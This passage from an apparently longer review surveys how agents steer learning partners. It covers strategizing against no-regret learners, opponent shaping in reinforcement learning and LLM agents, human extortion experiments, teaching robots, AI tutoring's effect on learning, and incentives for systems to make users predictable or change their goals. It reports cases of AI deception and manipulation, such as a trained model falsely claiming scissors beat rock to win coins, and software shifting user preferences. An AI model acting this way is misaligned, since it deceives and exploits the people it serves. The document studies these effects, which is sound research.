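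Her memory determines how hard she is to convert. After 200 yields, the car would need 21 collisions and then 105 rounds to recover. If she instead corrected her estimate with a learning rate of 0.2, one collision would lower it from nearly 1 to about 0.8, and the car would break even after five rounds. A car that maximised the sum of both sides' points, rather than its own, would never try to convert her, since every outcome without a collision totals 2 and every collision totals −20.

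### What a planner can count on

The car in this example ends up earning its Stackelberg value. This is the most a leader can average by committing to a strategy, possibly a random one, when the follower gives its best response, as Sadigh's car assumed drivers would. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, prove that over a long game a planner can get almost this much per round from any no-regret learner without knowing how she learns, provided that none of her actions is weakly dominated by the others.

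The planner plays its Stackelberg strategy every round, adjusted slightly so that the intended response is strictly the learner's best. Any other response then lowers the learner's payoff by at least a fixed amount. Since her total regret must grow more slowly than the number of rounds, the share of rounds in which she responds differently must shrink toward zero.

Often the planner can get no more than its Stackelberg value. This is true in a constant-sum game, where whatever one side gains the other loses, because a no-regret learner does about as well as if she had known the planner's overall mix of actions and played her best reply to it.

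The same limit applies in any game if the learner has no swap regret. This means that for each action she took, no other action would have done noticeably better across the rounds in which she took it. Each action is therefore close to a best response to the planner's average play in those rounds. The planner could have done as well by committing to that average play, so its payoff per round in those rounds is no higher than the Stackelberg value.

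A no-regret learner with only two actions also has no swap regret. The learner could swap to going every time, yielding every time, or exchanging the two actions, and the regret for the exchange is the sum of the other two regrets. This applies to a commuter who can only go or yield, but it doesn't help her, because the car's Stackelberg value of 2 is already the highest payoff in the table. The commuter who counts yields is not strictly a no-regret learner, because her choices are deterministic. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, shows that an opponent can make any deterministic learner choose badly round after round, which is why the standard algorithms randomise.

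### Profiting from an outdated average

When the learner has three actions, a planner can sometimes beat its Stackelberg value. Deng and colleagues prove this with the following game, shown here with a payoff of 0.02 where theirs has a small variable amount. The planner chooses the row, and its payoff comes first:

| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0.02 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

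The planner can't get more than 0 from any commitment. If it plays Bottom more than half the time, the learner chooses Mid and the planner gets −2. If it plays Bottom half the time or less, it averages at most 0 whichever column the learner chooses.

Now suppose the learner always takes the action with the highest running total. The planner plays Top for 500 rounds and earns almost nothing. By then, the learner's totals are 10 for Left, 0 for Right and −500 for Mid. The planner then plays Bottom for another 500 rounds. Left loses its lead after ten of these rounds, and the learner switches to Right, which gives the planner 2 points a round. Mid would now give the learner 1 point a round, but its total starts at −500 and catches up with Right's only as the game ends. The planner collects about 980 points, an average of nearly 1 a round.

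The learner finishes with 0 points. No single action would have earned her more over the whole game, so by the ordinary measure she has no regret. But her swap regret is large, because in the 490 rounds when she played Right, Mid would have earned her 490 points. Hartline explains that a no-swap-regret learner gathers new data whenever it changes action. After moving to Right, it would see almost immediately that Mid was better.

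The plan works against "mean-based" learners, which rarely take an action that would have earned far less so far than the best one. One example is multiplicative weights, also called Hedge, a standard algorithm that makes actions more likely the more they would have earned so far. Strickland and colleagues found that many people give recent events more weight, so the plan probably works less well against people. A learner who tracked each column's payoff with a learning rate of 0.2 would give the planner its 2 points in only three rounds before moving to Mid.

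Avoiding swap regret has drawbacks too. *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (2024) points out that in some games both sides do better when the learner can be manipulated. Hartline gives a game in which even a little remaining regret lets the planner earn far more than its Stackelberg value, so the learner may take a long time to become protected. Preventing manipulation in games with private information or several stages requires a stronger condition. *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2025) shows that one such condition, no profile swap regret, is enough in a wide class of these games.

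### Why the best plan can be out of reach

A planner that knows exactly how its partner learns may still be unable to work out its best plan. Deng and colleagues treat the learner's running totals as a position that the planner's actions move, and the learner's next action depends on which region that position is in. They left open how to find the best path.

*Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (2025) proves that, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no efficient algorithm can find, for every game, a plan against multiplicative weights that comes within a small fixed loss per round of the best one. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) extends this result to mean-based learners more generally and shows that the problem stays hard even if the planner can randomise. The problem is easy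 in zero-sum games, where the planner can best-respond to the learner's current mix each round. No other plan could do much better, because the learner's regret is small.

The hardness results concern the worst cases among games with many actions. They don't protect a commuter from being steered at a merge where each side has only two actions, because the calculation there is easy.

Lack of information is a more practical obstacle. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) notes that work on steering often makes strong assumptions about what the planner knows. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) constructs games in which finding the Stackelberg strategy by trial and error takes exponentially many rounds against a particular mean-based learner. To see how she responds to something new, the planner has to outweigh everything she remembers, just as it takes 21 collisions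 to undo 200 yields. In these games, the search is efficient against a learner with no swap regret, a property that also protects her from manipulation.

Other planners use information or money. *A Soft Inducement Framework for Incentive-Aided Steering of No-Regret Players* (Yorulmaz, Velicheti and colleagues, 2025) studies a mediator who wants two players to settle on a chosen pair of actions. The paper finds that information alone can't always achieve this, and that some targets require a constant payment every round.

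### Shaping a partner's next lesson

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, both sides usually learn at once. *A Controllability Perspective on Steering Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Learners in Games* (2026) observes that no-regret learners treat other players' strategic moves as signals from the environment. In opponent shaping, one or both agents drop this assumption and choose their behaviour for its effect on how the other learns.

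Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced the best-known method, LOLA. Let $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ be the adjustable parameters of two agents' policies, and $V_1$ and $V_2$ their expected total rewards. A "naive" learner changes $\theta_1$ to raise $V_1$ as though $\theta_2$ were fixed. A LOLA agent tries to raise the reward it will get after its partner's next learning step:

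$$V_1(\theta_1,\,\theta_2+\Delta\theta_2),\qquad \Delta\theta_2=\eta\,\nabla_{\theta_2}V_2(\theta_1,\theta_2)$$

Here η is the size of the partner's step. Differentiating through that step adds a second term to the agent's own update, whose size is δ:

$$\Delta\theta_1=\delta\,\nabla_{\theta_1}V_1+\delta\eta\,\big(\nabla_{\theta_2}V_1\big)^{\top}\nabla_{\theta_1}\nabla_{\theta_2}V_2$$

The new term combines how much the agent would gain from a change in its partner with how much the agent's policy changes the direction of the partner's learning. The indirect term in Sadigh's planner had a similar form, but it described how a driver reacts rather than how a partner learns.

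Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player loses 1 point a round if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, that player loses nothing and its partner loses 3. Over 50 training runs, pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98 a round, close to the −2 they would get by always defecting. LOLA pairs averaged −1.06. They played tit-for-tat with probability 81%, compared with 20.8% for naive learners. Tit-for-tat starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move, so the partner scores higher by cooperating and learns to do so.

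In a separate comparison, a LOLA agent earned −1.28 when paired with a naive learner, which earned −1.54. Both scores were higher than the −1.99 a naive learner earned with another naive learner. Shaping can therefore leave both sides better off, even when one gains more than the other.

LOLA requires its partner's learning rule, rewards and current parameters. In a coin-collecting game, about 80% of the coins LOLA agents took were their own colour rather than their partner's when they had access to each other's parameters, but only about 60% were when they had to estimate the parameters from behaviour. LOLA also looks only one step ahead and treats every partner as naive, even another LOLA agent. *COLA* (2022) calls this "arrogant" behaviour and develops a more consistent version.

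*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (2022) avoids assuming a learning rule for the partner. Its method, M-FOS, treats each full game as one move in a longer game and trains the shaper on its total reward across all the games. The partner keeps learning throughout, and the shaper discovers by trial and error how its behaviour changes the partner, much as LILI did with scripted partners. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) simplifies the design. Both approaches need many repeated trials with a partner who keeps learning, which are hard to arrange with people such as commuters, though easy with software.

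The training partner also affects what the shaper learns. According to *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024), M-FOS commonly learns to exploit when it trains against naive learners and to reciprocate when it trains against another shaper.

### Cooperation or extraction among language models

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, apply the longer-horizon approach to two copies of a small Google language model. The partner updates after every game of 20 rounds. The shaper updates only after five games, so its reward includes the results of the partner's learning. Its prompt also lists how often each outcome has occurred. After training, the pairs had these average rewards per round:

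| Game | Two ordinary learners, each | Shaper | Shaper's partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Matching pennies | About 0 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, with a bonus to the shaper for mutual cooperation | 1.00 | 5.88 | 2.86 |

Chicken has the same structure as the merging game. With two ordinary learners, either one might end up giving way, but with a shaper, the partner always gave way. In the stag hunt, hunting stag gives the highest reward, but only if both players do it, so the shaper benefited from leading its partner to the better outcome.

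The two prisoner's dilemmas give the clearest comparison because they used the same model, training method and partner payoffs, and differed only in the shaper's reward for mutual cooperation. Changing that reward raised the partner's earnings from 0.10 to 2.86. Adding the partner's payoff to the shaper's did not work as well, because in the resulting equilibrium the shaper cooperated while its partner defected. A planner rewarded for its partner's payoff may still need an incentive to resist exploitation.

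The matching pennies result also shows that such a partner can behave very differently from the learners in the theorems. The game is zero-sum, and a no-regret learner would keep the shaper's average payoff close to 0 over a long game. The shaper won almost every round, although this was in a test after training, when the partner had stopped updating.

Language models can learn to exploit a partner without any shaping method. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained several families of models with ordinary reinforcement learning, and all of them became greedy. They also trained a model against GPT-OSS-120B, a larger OpenAI model whose weights stayed fixed, in a game about dividing coins. Each player held rock, paper or scissors, and the coins were worth more to the player with the winning hand. The trained model sometimes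 claimed that scissors beat rock and asked for more coins, and GPT-OSS-120B, running with low reasoning effort, accepted this.

Piche and colleagues then used Advantage Alignment, a shaping method that replaces the usual training signal for agent 1 with

$$A_t^1+\beta\gamma\,A_t^2\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{t-k}A_k^1$$

The advantages $A_t^1$ and $A_t^2$ measure how much better than expected the current action is for each agent, γ is the discount factor and β sets the strength of the shaping. The added term favours actions that help agent 1's partner if agent 1 has recently done well, and actions that hurt the partner if agent 1 has done badly. The trained agents cooperated with each other and punished greed, and when Piche and colleagues trained a new agent to beat them, it learned to cooperate. However, the original agents still took somewhat more than their share from partners who always cooperated.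 Two of the eight training runs ended with greedy agents, and training requires access to the other agent's advantages.

The method in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) needs neither that access nor an assumed learning rule. Agents played half their games against another learning agent and half against randomly chosen fixed strategies, and had to work out from the play which kind they faced. This taught them to adapt within a game, which made them open to extortion, in which the other player rewards cooperation just enough to sustain it and takes most of the gain. When two agents that had learned to extort faced each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation. Agents that trained without the fixed strategies, or that knew in advance whom they faced, ended up defecting.

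Cooperation in these experiments depends on each side being able to shape the other. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) reports the same pattern, with learning-aware agents extorting naive partners and cooperating with one another. How people fare with such agents therefore depends partly on whether they can influence the agents in return.

### People who refuse a profitable deal

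None of these proofs or training experiments involved people. Some evidence supports applying regret to human behaviour. Hartline describes work by Nisan and Noti in which a method based on low regret predicted data from human experiments better than classical models did. But the theorems also assume that the learner cares only about the payoffs in the table, and they describe averages over a long game.

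*Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014) tested extortion on 60 students. Each played 60 rounds against a program without being told that the opponent was a program. The harshest program never cooperated after the student defected, and after both had cooperated, it cooperated again only 69% of the time. A student would have earned the most money against it by always cooperating, but the program's gain over mutual defection would then have been three times the student's.

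The extortionate programs earned more than the students they played, but the generous programs earned over 18% more than the extortionate ones. Students cooperated with the generous programs 67.7% of the time and with the extortionate ones only 34.2% of the time. When a student cooperated 10% less with the harshest program, the program lost 2.9 cents a round and the student lost 1.1 cents. More than half of the participants said a concern for equality affected their decisions. A planner that assumed they wanted only money would have predicted the wrong response.

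People do not always resist extortion. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2016) varied the length of the game and whether the 256 students taking part knew they were playing a computer. Extortion earned more than generosity only when the game lasted 500 rounds and the students knew. In that case, extortion earned 2.943 points a round and generosity earned 2.263, and students' cooperation with the extortionate program rose from 56% in the first 100 rounds to 76% in the last 100. Students responded differently to the same program with the same payoffs depending on what they believed about it, so a learning rule fitted under one belief may fail under another. Both conditions could hold for robotaxis, because drivers already know they are dealing with machines and a large fleet could give them many encounters.

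Bargaining power also matters. *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* (D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo, 2021) found that people try to extort one another but succeed only in games where extortion can be part of an equilibrium. In other games, their attempts made cooperation break down. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, some participants had the power to replace their partners. Those who used extortion earned 27.1 cents and their partners earned 16.1, while those who did not use it earned 22.1.

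## How do robots and software teach their human partners?

The planners in these games profited from what their partners learned, and whether the partners gained too depended on the payoffs. A teaching robot plans in the same way, but its reward rises as the person's beliefs become more accurate. It chooses experiences that move her internal model, $\theta_H$, towards the truth, $\theta^*$, while interfering as little as it can. Tian and colleagues write this reward as

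$$r_R=-\lVert\theta_H-\theta^*\rVert^2-\lVert a-a_H\rVert^2$$

Here $a_H$ is the person's command and $a$ is what the machine does. In the experiments the person and the robot share control equally, so $a=\tfrac12 a_R+\tfrac12 a_H$. The first term penalises the person's error about how the robot works, and without it the robot would just copy her. The second term penalises the robot for departing from her command, which is its only incentive to hand back control.

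Suppose her estimate is off by 1, and each unit of intervention removes one unit of error. If the robot does nothing, its penalty is 1. If it considers only the next step, it intervenes by 0.5, which adds a penalty of 0.25 and leaves an error that adds another 0.25. If it looks further ahead, it intervenes by about 0.62, because any remaining error adds to the penalty at every later step. Either way, the intervention shrinks along with the error, and once she understands the machine, the robot does best by carrying out her commands unchanged.

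Tian and colleagues tested this on simulated people, using the learning dynamics the team had fitted to recordings. They compared the teaching robot with one that was given the simulated person's true learning rule, one that did not intervene and one that perturbed the person's commands at random. The teaching robot did about as well as the one given the rule and corrected the person's beliefs significantly faster than the other two.

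It also stopped intervening on its own in three of the four combinations of task and learner. The exception was the threshold learner with the robot arm. This learner ignores small discrepancies, so the last errors persisted and the robot kept intervening to reduce them. The objective therefore doesn't guarantee that teaching will end. A designer who wants the robot to stop teaching such a learner has to add a limit, such as a penalty for intervening that rises over time.

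### A robot arm with a hidden bias

In the study with real people, participants steered a seven-jointed Jaco arm by pointing a finger at a webcam. They had to trace a diamond by moving the arm's hand to four goals on a table. Software gave the arm a bias in one of two directions, so it didn't go quite where they pointed. Twelve people first learned to steer without help, and recordings of them were used for the learning model. Another ten then took part in the test.

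Tian and colleagues gave each person two robot arms with different biases, because people carry what they learn from steering one biased arm over to the next. One arm taught the participant, while the other only followed commands. The researchers varied the order of the arms and which bias each had. Participants made three attempts per biased arm, each lasting about a minute. Between the two arms, they steered one with no added bias to reset their expectations.

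The researchers judged people's understanding by how far each command was from the best command under the arm's true physics. People's commands were significantly closer to the best ones with the teaching arm (F(1,19) = 12.943, p = 0.001). The interaction between teaching and stage (first or second half) was marginal (p = 0.098), and the researchers did no follow-up tests, so it is unclear whether the benefit grew with experience.

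Participants reported no significant difference in how much their performance had improved (p = 0.689) or how well they understood the arm (p = 0.299). Tian and colleagues suggest that the sessions were too short for people to notice a benefit. With only ten participants, the survey could also have missed a modest difference.

The robot taught mainly by exaggerating. Early on, it made the bias look larger than it was, and its actions differed from the operator's commands. As her commands improved, its actions came to match them. The robot exaggerated because it planned with a model in which surprising observations change people's beliefs faster, not because anyone had programmed it to exaggerate.

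The delta rule shows why this can work. Suppose the arm drifts by 0.15, the operator starts out expecting no drift, and her learning rate is 0.2. After three accurate observations, her estimate is 0.07. If the robot doubles the apparent drift to 0.30, three observations bring her estimate to 0.146, which would take 17 accurate observations. The robot must then stop exaggerating, or she will overshoot. It also has to know how fast she learns. With a learning rate of 0.4, the same three exaggerated observations would bring her estimate to 0.235, more than 50% above the true drift.

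Experiments on motor learning also suggest that larger errors can help. In *It Pays to Go Off-Track*, Williams, Tremblay and Carnahan (2016) had people trace a curve with a device that reduced their errors, increased them or did neither. The people whose errors it increased performed worst during practice, but tests a day later showed that the treatment had helped them learn.

The arm study had no such later test. Some people later steered the other arm alone, but it had a different bias. The teaching arm kept half the control throughout, so nobody steered that arm without help after being taught. Measuring the person's own command, rather than the arm's movement, partly deals with this. But the best command depends on where the arm is, and a robot that keeps the arm near the path may make the next command easier to get right. The statistics also deserve some caution, because the test has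 19 degrees of freedom and so seems to have counted each person's two sessions separately. Comparing ten people with themselves would leave nine.

### Choosing what to show

A robot can also teach by demonstration, without touching the controls. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, model the difference between doing a task and showing somebody how to do it. Someone doing a task takes an efficient route. Someone showing it picks the demonstration *j* that would best reveal the reward function *R*, which here stands for what matters in the task:

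$$P_{\text{show}}(j\mid R)\;\propto\;P_{\text{observer}}(R\mid j)^{\kappa}$$

The observer assumes the demonstrator is simply doing the task, and uses Bayes' rule to work out which reward would explain the demonstration. The number κ sets how strongly the teacher favours the clearest demonstration.

Ho and colleagues give the example of teaching "even numbers". The sets {2, 2, 2} and {2, 18, 202} both fit, and a random draw with replacement is equally likely to produce either. But suppose a learner initially considers "even numbers up to 202" and "the number 2" equally likely. There are 101 even numbers in that range, so seeing {2, 2, 2} shifts the odds to more than a million to one in favour of "the number 2", which is wrong. Seeing {2, 18, 202} instead would rule out "the number 2".

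A car teaches a commuter little about itself if it yields when she and a pedestrian are both waiting, because she can't tell which of them it stopped for. It would teach her more by yielding when only one of them is there.

People teach like this without instruction. In the first experiment, 60 people moved through a grid with three possible goals, trying either to reach a goal or to show a partner where it was. Those showing a partner took the more revealing route on about 1.8 of every three trials, compared with 1.05 for those doing the task (F(1,57) = 16.17, p < .001). In the second experiment, some coloured tiles were safe and stepping on others lost them points. People doing the task went efficiently to the goal, while people showing it wandered across the safe colours and looped back and forth where two of them met.

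A standard reward-learning algorithm learned better from the wandering paths. In these experiments, however, people did the teaching, and the researchers measured how well an algorithm learned. The results support the model of how a teacher chooses, but they don't show that people would learn more from a robot that chose the same way.

### Breaking a skill into parts

Teleoperators had only a few numbers to learn, but parking a car or driving a racing lap involves many skills, and nobody has a good model of how practice changes them all. In *Assistive Teaching of Motor Control Tasks to Humans*, Srivastava, Bıyık and colleagues (2022) describe the ideal teacher as a planner whose hidden state is the student's whole policy. This planner would need a model of human learning, which they lack, so they use a shortcut.

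An algorithm cuts recordings of an expert into short segments and groups similar ones into skills. The student then tries a varied set of tasks, and the algorithm looks for skills that the expert used and the student didn't. Finally, it builds drills that repeat a weak skill alongside the skills that usually accompany it.

The researchers tried this with people parking a simulated car by joystick and writing Balinese characters with a mouse or trackpad. Students who practised the most common skills separately improved about 40% more than students who did a similar amount of practice on whole tasks. Cutting the recordings into equal lengths of time instead worked significantly worse for parking, but not for writing.

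The evidence for personalising the drills is weaker. Students with individual drills improved only marginally more than those who practised the common skills (p ≈ .06 for writing and .09 for parking). In parking, they also found their practice less helpful. Yet in situations where the expert reversed into the space, they did so 53% of the time, compared with 27% for the others. The software had drilled many of them in reversing because they were bad at it, which may explain both results.

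A student's weakest skill isn't always the best one to practise next. Srivastava, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Autonomy for Proximal Teaching*, look instead for the skill that improves most when the student has help. Educational psychologists call the gap between what a learner can do alone and with help the zone of proximal development. The researchers' method, Z-COACH, estimates it for each skill *k*:

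$$\mathrm{zpd}(k)=\sum_i p_{k,i}\,\big(\text{score}_i^{\text{helped}}-\text{score}_i^{\text{alone}}\big)$$

The sum runs over segments *i* of a racetrack, and $p_{k,i}$ is the probability that segment *i* calls for skill *k*. If a driver brakes badly even with help, braking gets a low value and can be taught later. A professional racing coach who watched the drivers similarly said that most needed to improve their throttle control before practising braking. With strong assistance, the method's choice of skill matched the coach's more than 90% of the time.

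During coaching, the driver had full control of the chosen skill (steering, throttle or brake) while the software mostly controlled the other two. After five minutes of coaching, drivers' unaided lap times had fallen by 29 seconds and their lane-line crossings by about 33, compared with 11 seconds and about three crossings for drivers who had practised alone. One driver didn't feel "better" during the coaching but noticed an improvement in the laps that followed.

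### Review planned from a model of memory

When the task is to remember facts, the learner is simpler to model and the teacher can draw on over a century of research. People remember material better if they spread out their practice. *Improving Artificial Teachers by Considering How People Learn and Forget* (2021) uses a "psychologist" component to infer the state of the learner's memory from her answers, and a "planner" to choose the next item with future recall in mind.

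Lindsey, Shroyer and colleagues (2014), in *Improving Students' Long-Term Knowledge Retention Through Personalized Review*, tested a memory-based scheduler in a semester-long Spanish course with 179 eighth-grade students. Their model, DASH, estimates the chance that a student will recall an item from three quantities:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{recall})}{1-P(\text{recall})}=\text{ability}-\text{difficulty}+\text{effect of past study}$$

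A student's few attempts at a word are weak evidence of whether she still knows it, so DASH also uses other students' results on the same word and her own results on other words.

The software divided each chapter's words and sentences among three schedules. In the first, students kept reviewing the current chapter, as they had tended to do by themselves. In the second, they reviewed the previous chapter. The third used DASH to choose what each student would benefit most from seeing. Every student used all three schedules, with the same amount of review in each.

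On an end-of-semester exam, students retained 12.4% more of the DASH items than of the items from the current-chapter schedule, and 8.3% more than from the previous-chapter schedule. By a second exam 28 days later, these advantages had grown to 16.5% and 10.0%. The software sessions took up only about a tenth of students' time on the course.

It is less clear how much of the gain came from personalisation. DASH left an average of 4.7 days between reviews of an item, compared with 1.7 days for the previous-chapter schedule, and it returned to much older chapters. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that they changed both personalisation and spacing. They doubt that reviewing old material indiscriminately would have worked, but the trial did not test this.

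### Does the learning last when the help stops?

The Spanish exams measured learning, meaning what students could still do later without the software. Scores during practice measure performance with the software's help. These can be very different, as Shen, Yu and colleagues (2025) found in *Cyber Racing Coach*. They trained 48 people on a simulated racetrack with a motorised steering wheel. Everyone drove eight laps alone, then 25 training laps, and after a ten-minute break another eight laps alone. The average scores, out of 100, were:

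| Training | Alone, before | End of training | Alone, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 43.5 | About 70 | 68.0 |
| Full steering help | 39.2 | About 95 | 63.4 |
| Help that fades | 49.6 | About 85 | 86.8 |

With full help, the wheel was designed to cancel the driver's own force, so the training score of 95 mostly reflected the software's driving and overstated the drivers' own skill. These drivers still gained 24 points between the two sets of laps they drove alone, about the same as those who had trained without help.

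The fading group gained 37 points. The software reduced its help after good laps and increased it after bad ones, within limits that brought the help to zero by the end of training, so the group finished by practising under test conditions. This group also started with the highest scores, though the initial differences were not statistically significant.

Researchers in physical rehabilitation have long worried about too much help. *Learning a locomotor task* describes the "guidance hypothesis", which holds that physically guiding a movement impairs learning because people come to rely on the guidance. Tian and colleagues' teaching objective offers some protection against this reliance because it penalizes interventions. But the robot can only estimate what the person believes, and a person who steers well because of the help can look like someone who has learned.

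Chatbots make the same problem common outside the laboratory. An assistant that only answers questions helps with the current task and has no goal for what the person can do afterwards. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with nearly a thousand high-school mathematics students. According to *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), students with unrestricted GPT-4 did 48% better in practice than students without it, but 17% worse on an exam without AI. A tutor version with safeguards largely removed the harm. An earlier version of the 2024 paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, suggests that students had used unrestricted GPT-4 as a "crutch".

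*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern after only minutes of AI use. Participants solved fraction problems with or without GPT-5, and then everyone did three more unaided. Those who had used the AI got 57% right, against 74% for the others. But the researchers had excluded people who solved too few of the practice problems, and weak students could stay in the AI group by copying answers. When the researchers screened people with a pretest instead, the gap was smaller, at 71% against 77% (p = 0.019).

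How people used the AI seemed to affect how much they learned. In the second experiment, those who mostly asked for answers went on to get 65% right, while those who asked for hints or clarification got 76%, about the same as people without AI. The groups had similar pretest scores, but people chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for hints may have been more motivated to learn.

*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) points out that poor scores a few minutes after losing an assistant also don't show that a skill is permanently lost. Tests after longer delays have given mixed results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial by Barcaui in which 120 people took a surprise test after 45 days. Those who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied traditionally.

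*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reports the opposite. Students without AI improved by 1.02 standard deviations in one learning session, and students with access to AI improved by roughly a quarter more than that. A smaller advantage remained a week later.

AI can also teach about as well as people when teaching is its task. In a study of 2,383 students, *StudentBench* (2026) found equivalent learning gains from AI and human tutors for the GRE, an American graduate admissions test. The AI tutors planned lessons and wrote problems before working through them with the student, whereas the chatbot in the fractions experiments already had each solution and would give it to anyone who asked.

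High scores during practice and a feeling of progress don't reliably show which kind of help someone is getting. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), players with AI help ended a round of a board game holding 27 of its 64 discs, compared with 22 for players without it. They had no significant advantage once they played alone, and those who did better with the AI tended to do worse without it (ρ = −0.307). In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, access to AI raised students' test scores but not their ratings of their own knowledge. Similarly, the robot arm's operators steered better without feeling that they had improved.

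## When does reward favour predictable or compliant people?

A teaching robot's reward includes the person's understanding, but many other systems are rewarded for something people do, such as clicking a link or approving an answer. Their reward places no limits on how they change people along the way. The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues in *Human Compatible* (2019) that this rewards such systems for changing their users. His example is software that picks social media posts to get as many clicks as possible. In a passage quoted by the forum post *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*, Russell says the solution is to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", not just to show people what they already like. Once users are more predictable, the software can find posts they are likely to click. Russell adds that people with extreme political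 views tend to be more predictable.

The argument applies well beyond social media. If an agent's reward depends on what a person does, and the agent can change the preferences and beliefs that shape her behaviour, then changing them is one way to get reward. An agent that explores enough and takes into account rewards far enough in the future will do so whenever this yields more reward than the alternatives. This can happen without the designers intending it or the agent having a concept of a preference, because the agent only has to discover that some sequences of actions lead to higher reward.

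Suppose an agent earns 1 point for each correct prediction of a user's choice, and she is 60% predictable. The agent could spend five rounds shifting her tastes, during which its accuracy would drop to 40%, and afterwards she would be 90% predictable. Compared with not steering, it would lose 0.2 points a round for five rounds, or 1 point in total, and then gain 0.3 a round. It would first come out ahead after the ninth round, by 0.2 points. An agent that maximises its total over nine or more rounds will therefore steer her, while one that values only the present round will not. If the agent instead discounts an endless series of rounds, steering earns more when the discount factor γ is above about 0.83.

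If the agent earned points when the user accepted a suggestion, the same numbers would apply to making her more compliant. A user can also be predictable without being compliant. For example, one who ignores every post is perfectly predictable but earns no points for software scored on clicks.

The temporary loss in this example helps distinguish steering from serving existing tastes. Extreme posts may get clicks straight away, in which case the software would promote them even if nobody's views changed. According to the forum post, existing algorithms probably do not go further than this, because any gain from making people more predictable would probably be lost in the noise and be small next to the gain from showing them what they already want. Introducing a viewer to a new channel can also make her later clicks easier to predict without changing her tastes. A reply points out that Facebook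 has experimented with deep reinforcement learning for its notifications. Such an algorithm can plan ahead, but it is unclear whether planning made any difference there.

### Rewarding a partner for staying the same

Some designers write an incentive for stability into the reward. SILI (Stable Influencing of Latent Intent), the method that RILI outperformed in the tower-building study, comes from Wang, Shih and colleagues (2021), in *Influencing Towards Stable Multi-Agent Interactions*. It estimates the partner's strategy *z* much as LILI does, but adds a penalty when that strategy changes between encounters:

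$$r_{\text{total}}=(1-\beta)\,r_{\text{task}}-\beta\,d(z^{j},z^{j-1})$$

Here *j* counts encounters, *d* measures the distance between two strategies, and β sets how much stability matters relative to the task. In most tests, SILI sorted strategies into a few groups and received the penalty whenever the partner moved from one group to another.

An agent can make learning easier by keeping its partner to one strategy, because it then needs only one good response. Otherwise it has to learn a good response to every strategy the partner might use, and also how each strategy leads to the next. Wang and colleagues give the example of a ball falling between two volleyball teammates, where one steps away so that the other knows to take it.

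The experiments with SILI used seven simulated tasks with scripted partners. In a driving task, a slower car blocked the lane that the agent had last used, unless the agent had passed early on the left. SILI was the only method that learned to avoid all collisions. In another task, the agent had to make a detour near a "speaker" to stop the speaker from changing the code it used to name goals. SILI learned to do this after about 250 encounters. LILI, which had no stability reward, began to do it after about 1,250, but gave it up when its task reward fell. The stability reward therefore kept SILI from abandoning a detour whose benefit came only later.

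Stability can help both partners. The volleyball teammate benefits from knowing whose ball it is, and drivers benefit from a shared convention about passing. Wang and colleagues expect stabilising to do no long-run harm if at least one stable strategy gives the agent as much reward as any other strategy the partner could use. But their model doesn't include the partner's own reward, so a person could end up with a habit that suits the robot when another would suit her better.

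An agent does not always need a stable partner. LILI did well at the hidden-target game by moving the target back and forth in a pattern that LILI could predict. SILI's penalty would have discouraged this movement. Other planners, such as the drone that Sagheb and colleagues gave an entropy bonus, gain from a person's uncertainty, but they still benefit when the person complies.

### An assistant that changes the goal

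In simulations by Tian and colleagues, a robot changed the person it worked with, although it had no explicit reward for doing so. The two shared control of an arm. In one task, the person wanted to put an object in one of three trays and hadn't noticed that only one had enough room. In another, she moved the arm straight towards a cup, although a grasp from above was more likely to work. The robot was rewarded for success at the task, as the robot understood it, and penalised for departing from her commands.

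A robot that treated a person's goal as fixed opposed her commands for a while, then carried them out. Another robot planned with a model of how she learned, and it intervened more at the start. Her goal or preferred movement shifted towards the robot's, so the robot could intervene less later, and the total penalty on the task was lower.

As in the prediction example, the robot gives up some reward early on to get more later. The penalty for intervening gave it a reason to change what the person wanted, even though such a penalty might seem to protect her choices. Once she shares the robot's goal, the robot can pursue it without overriding her and incurring the penalty.

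The change was useful in these simulations because the robot was right about the trays and the cup. Tian and colleagues explicitly assume that "the robot knows best". The simulated people treated the arm's movement, half of which came from the robot, as evidence of which goal to pursue, so they could change goals without learning that a tray was full. A robot with a faulty sensor would have had the same incentive to lead them to the wrong goal.

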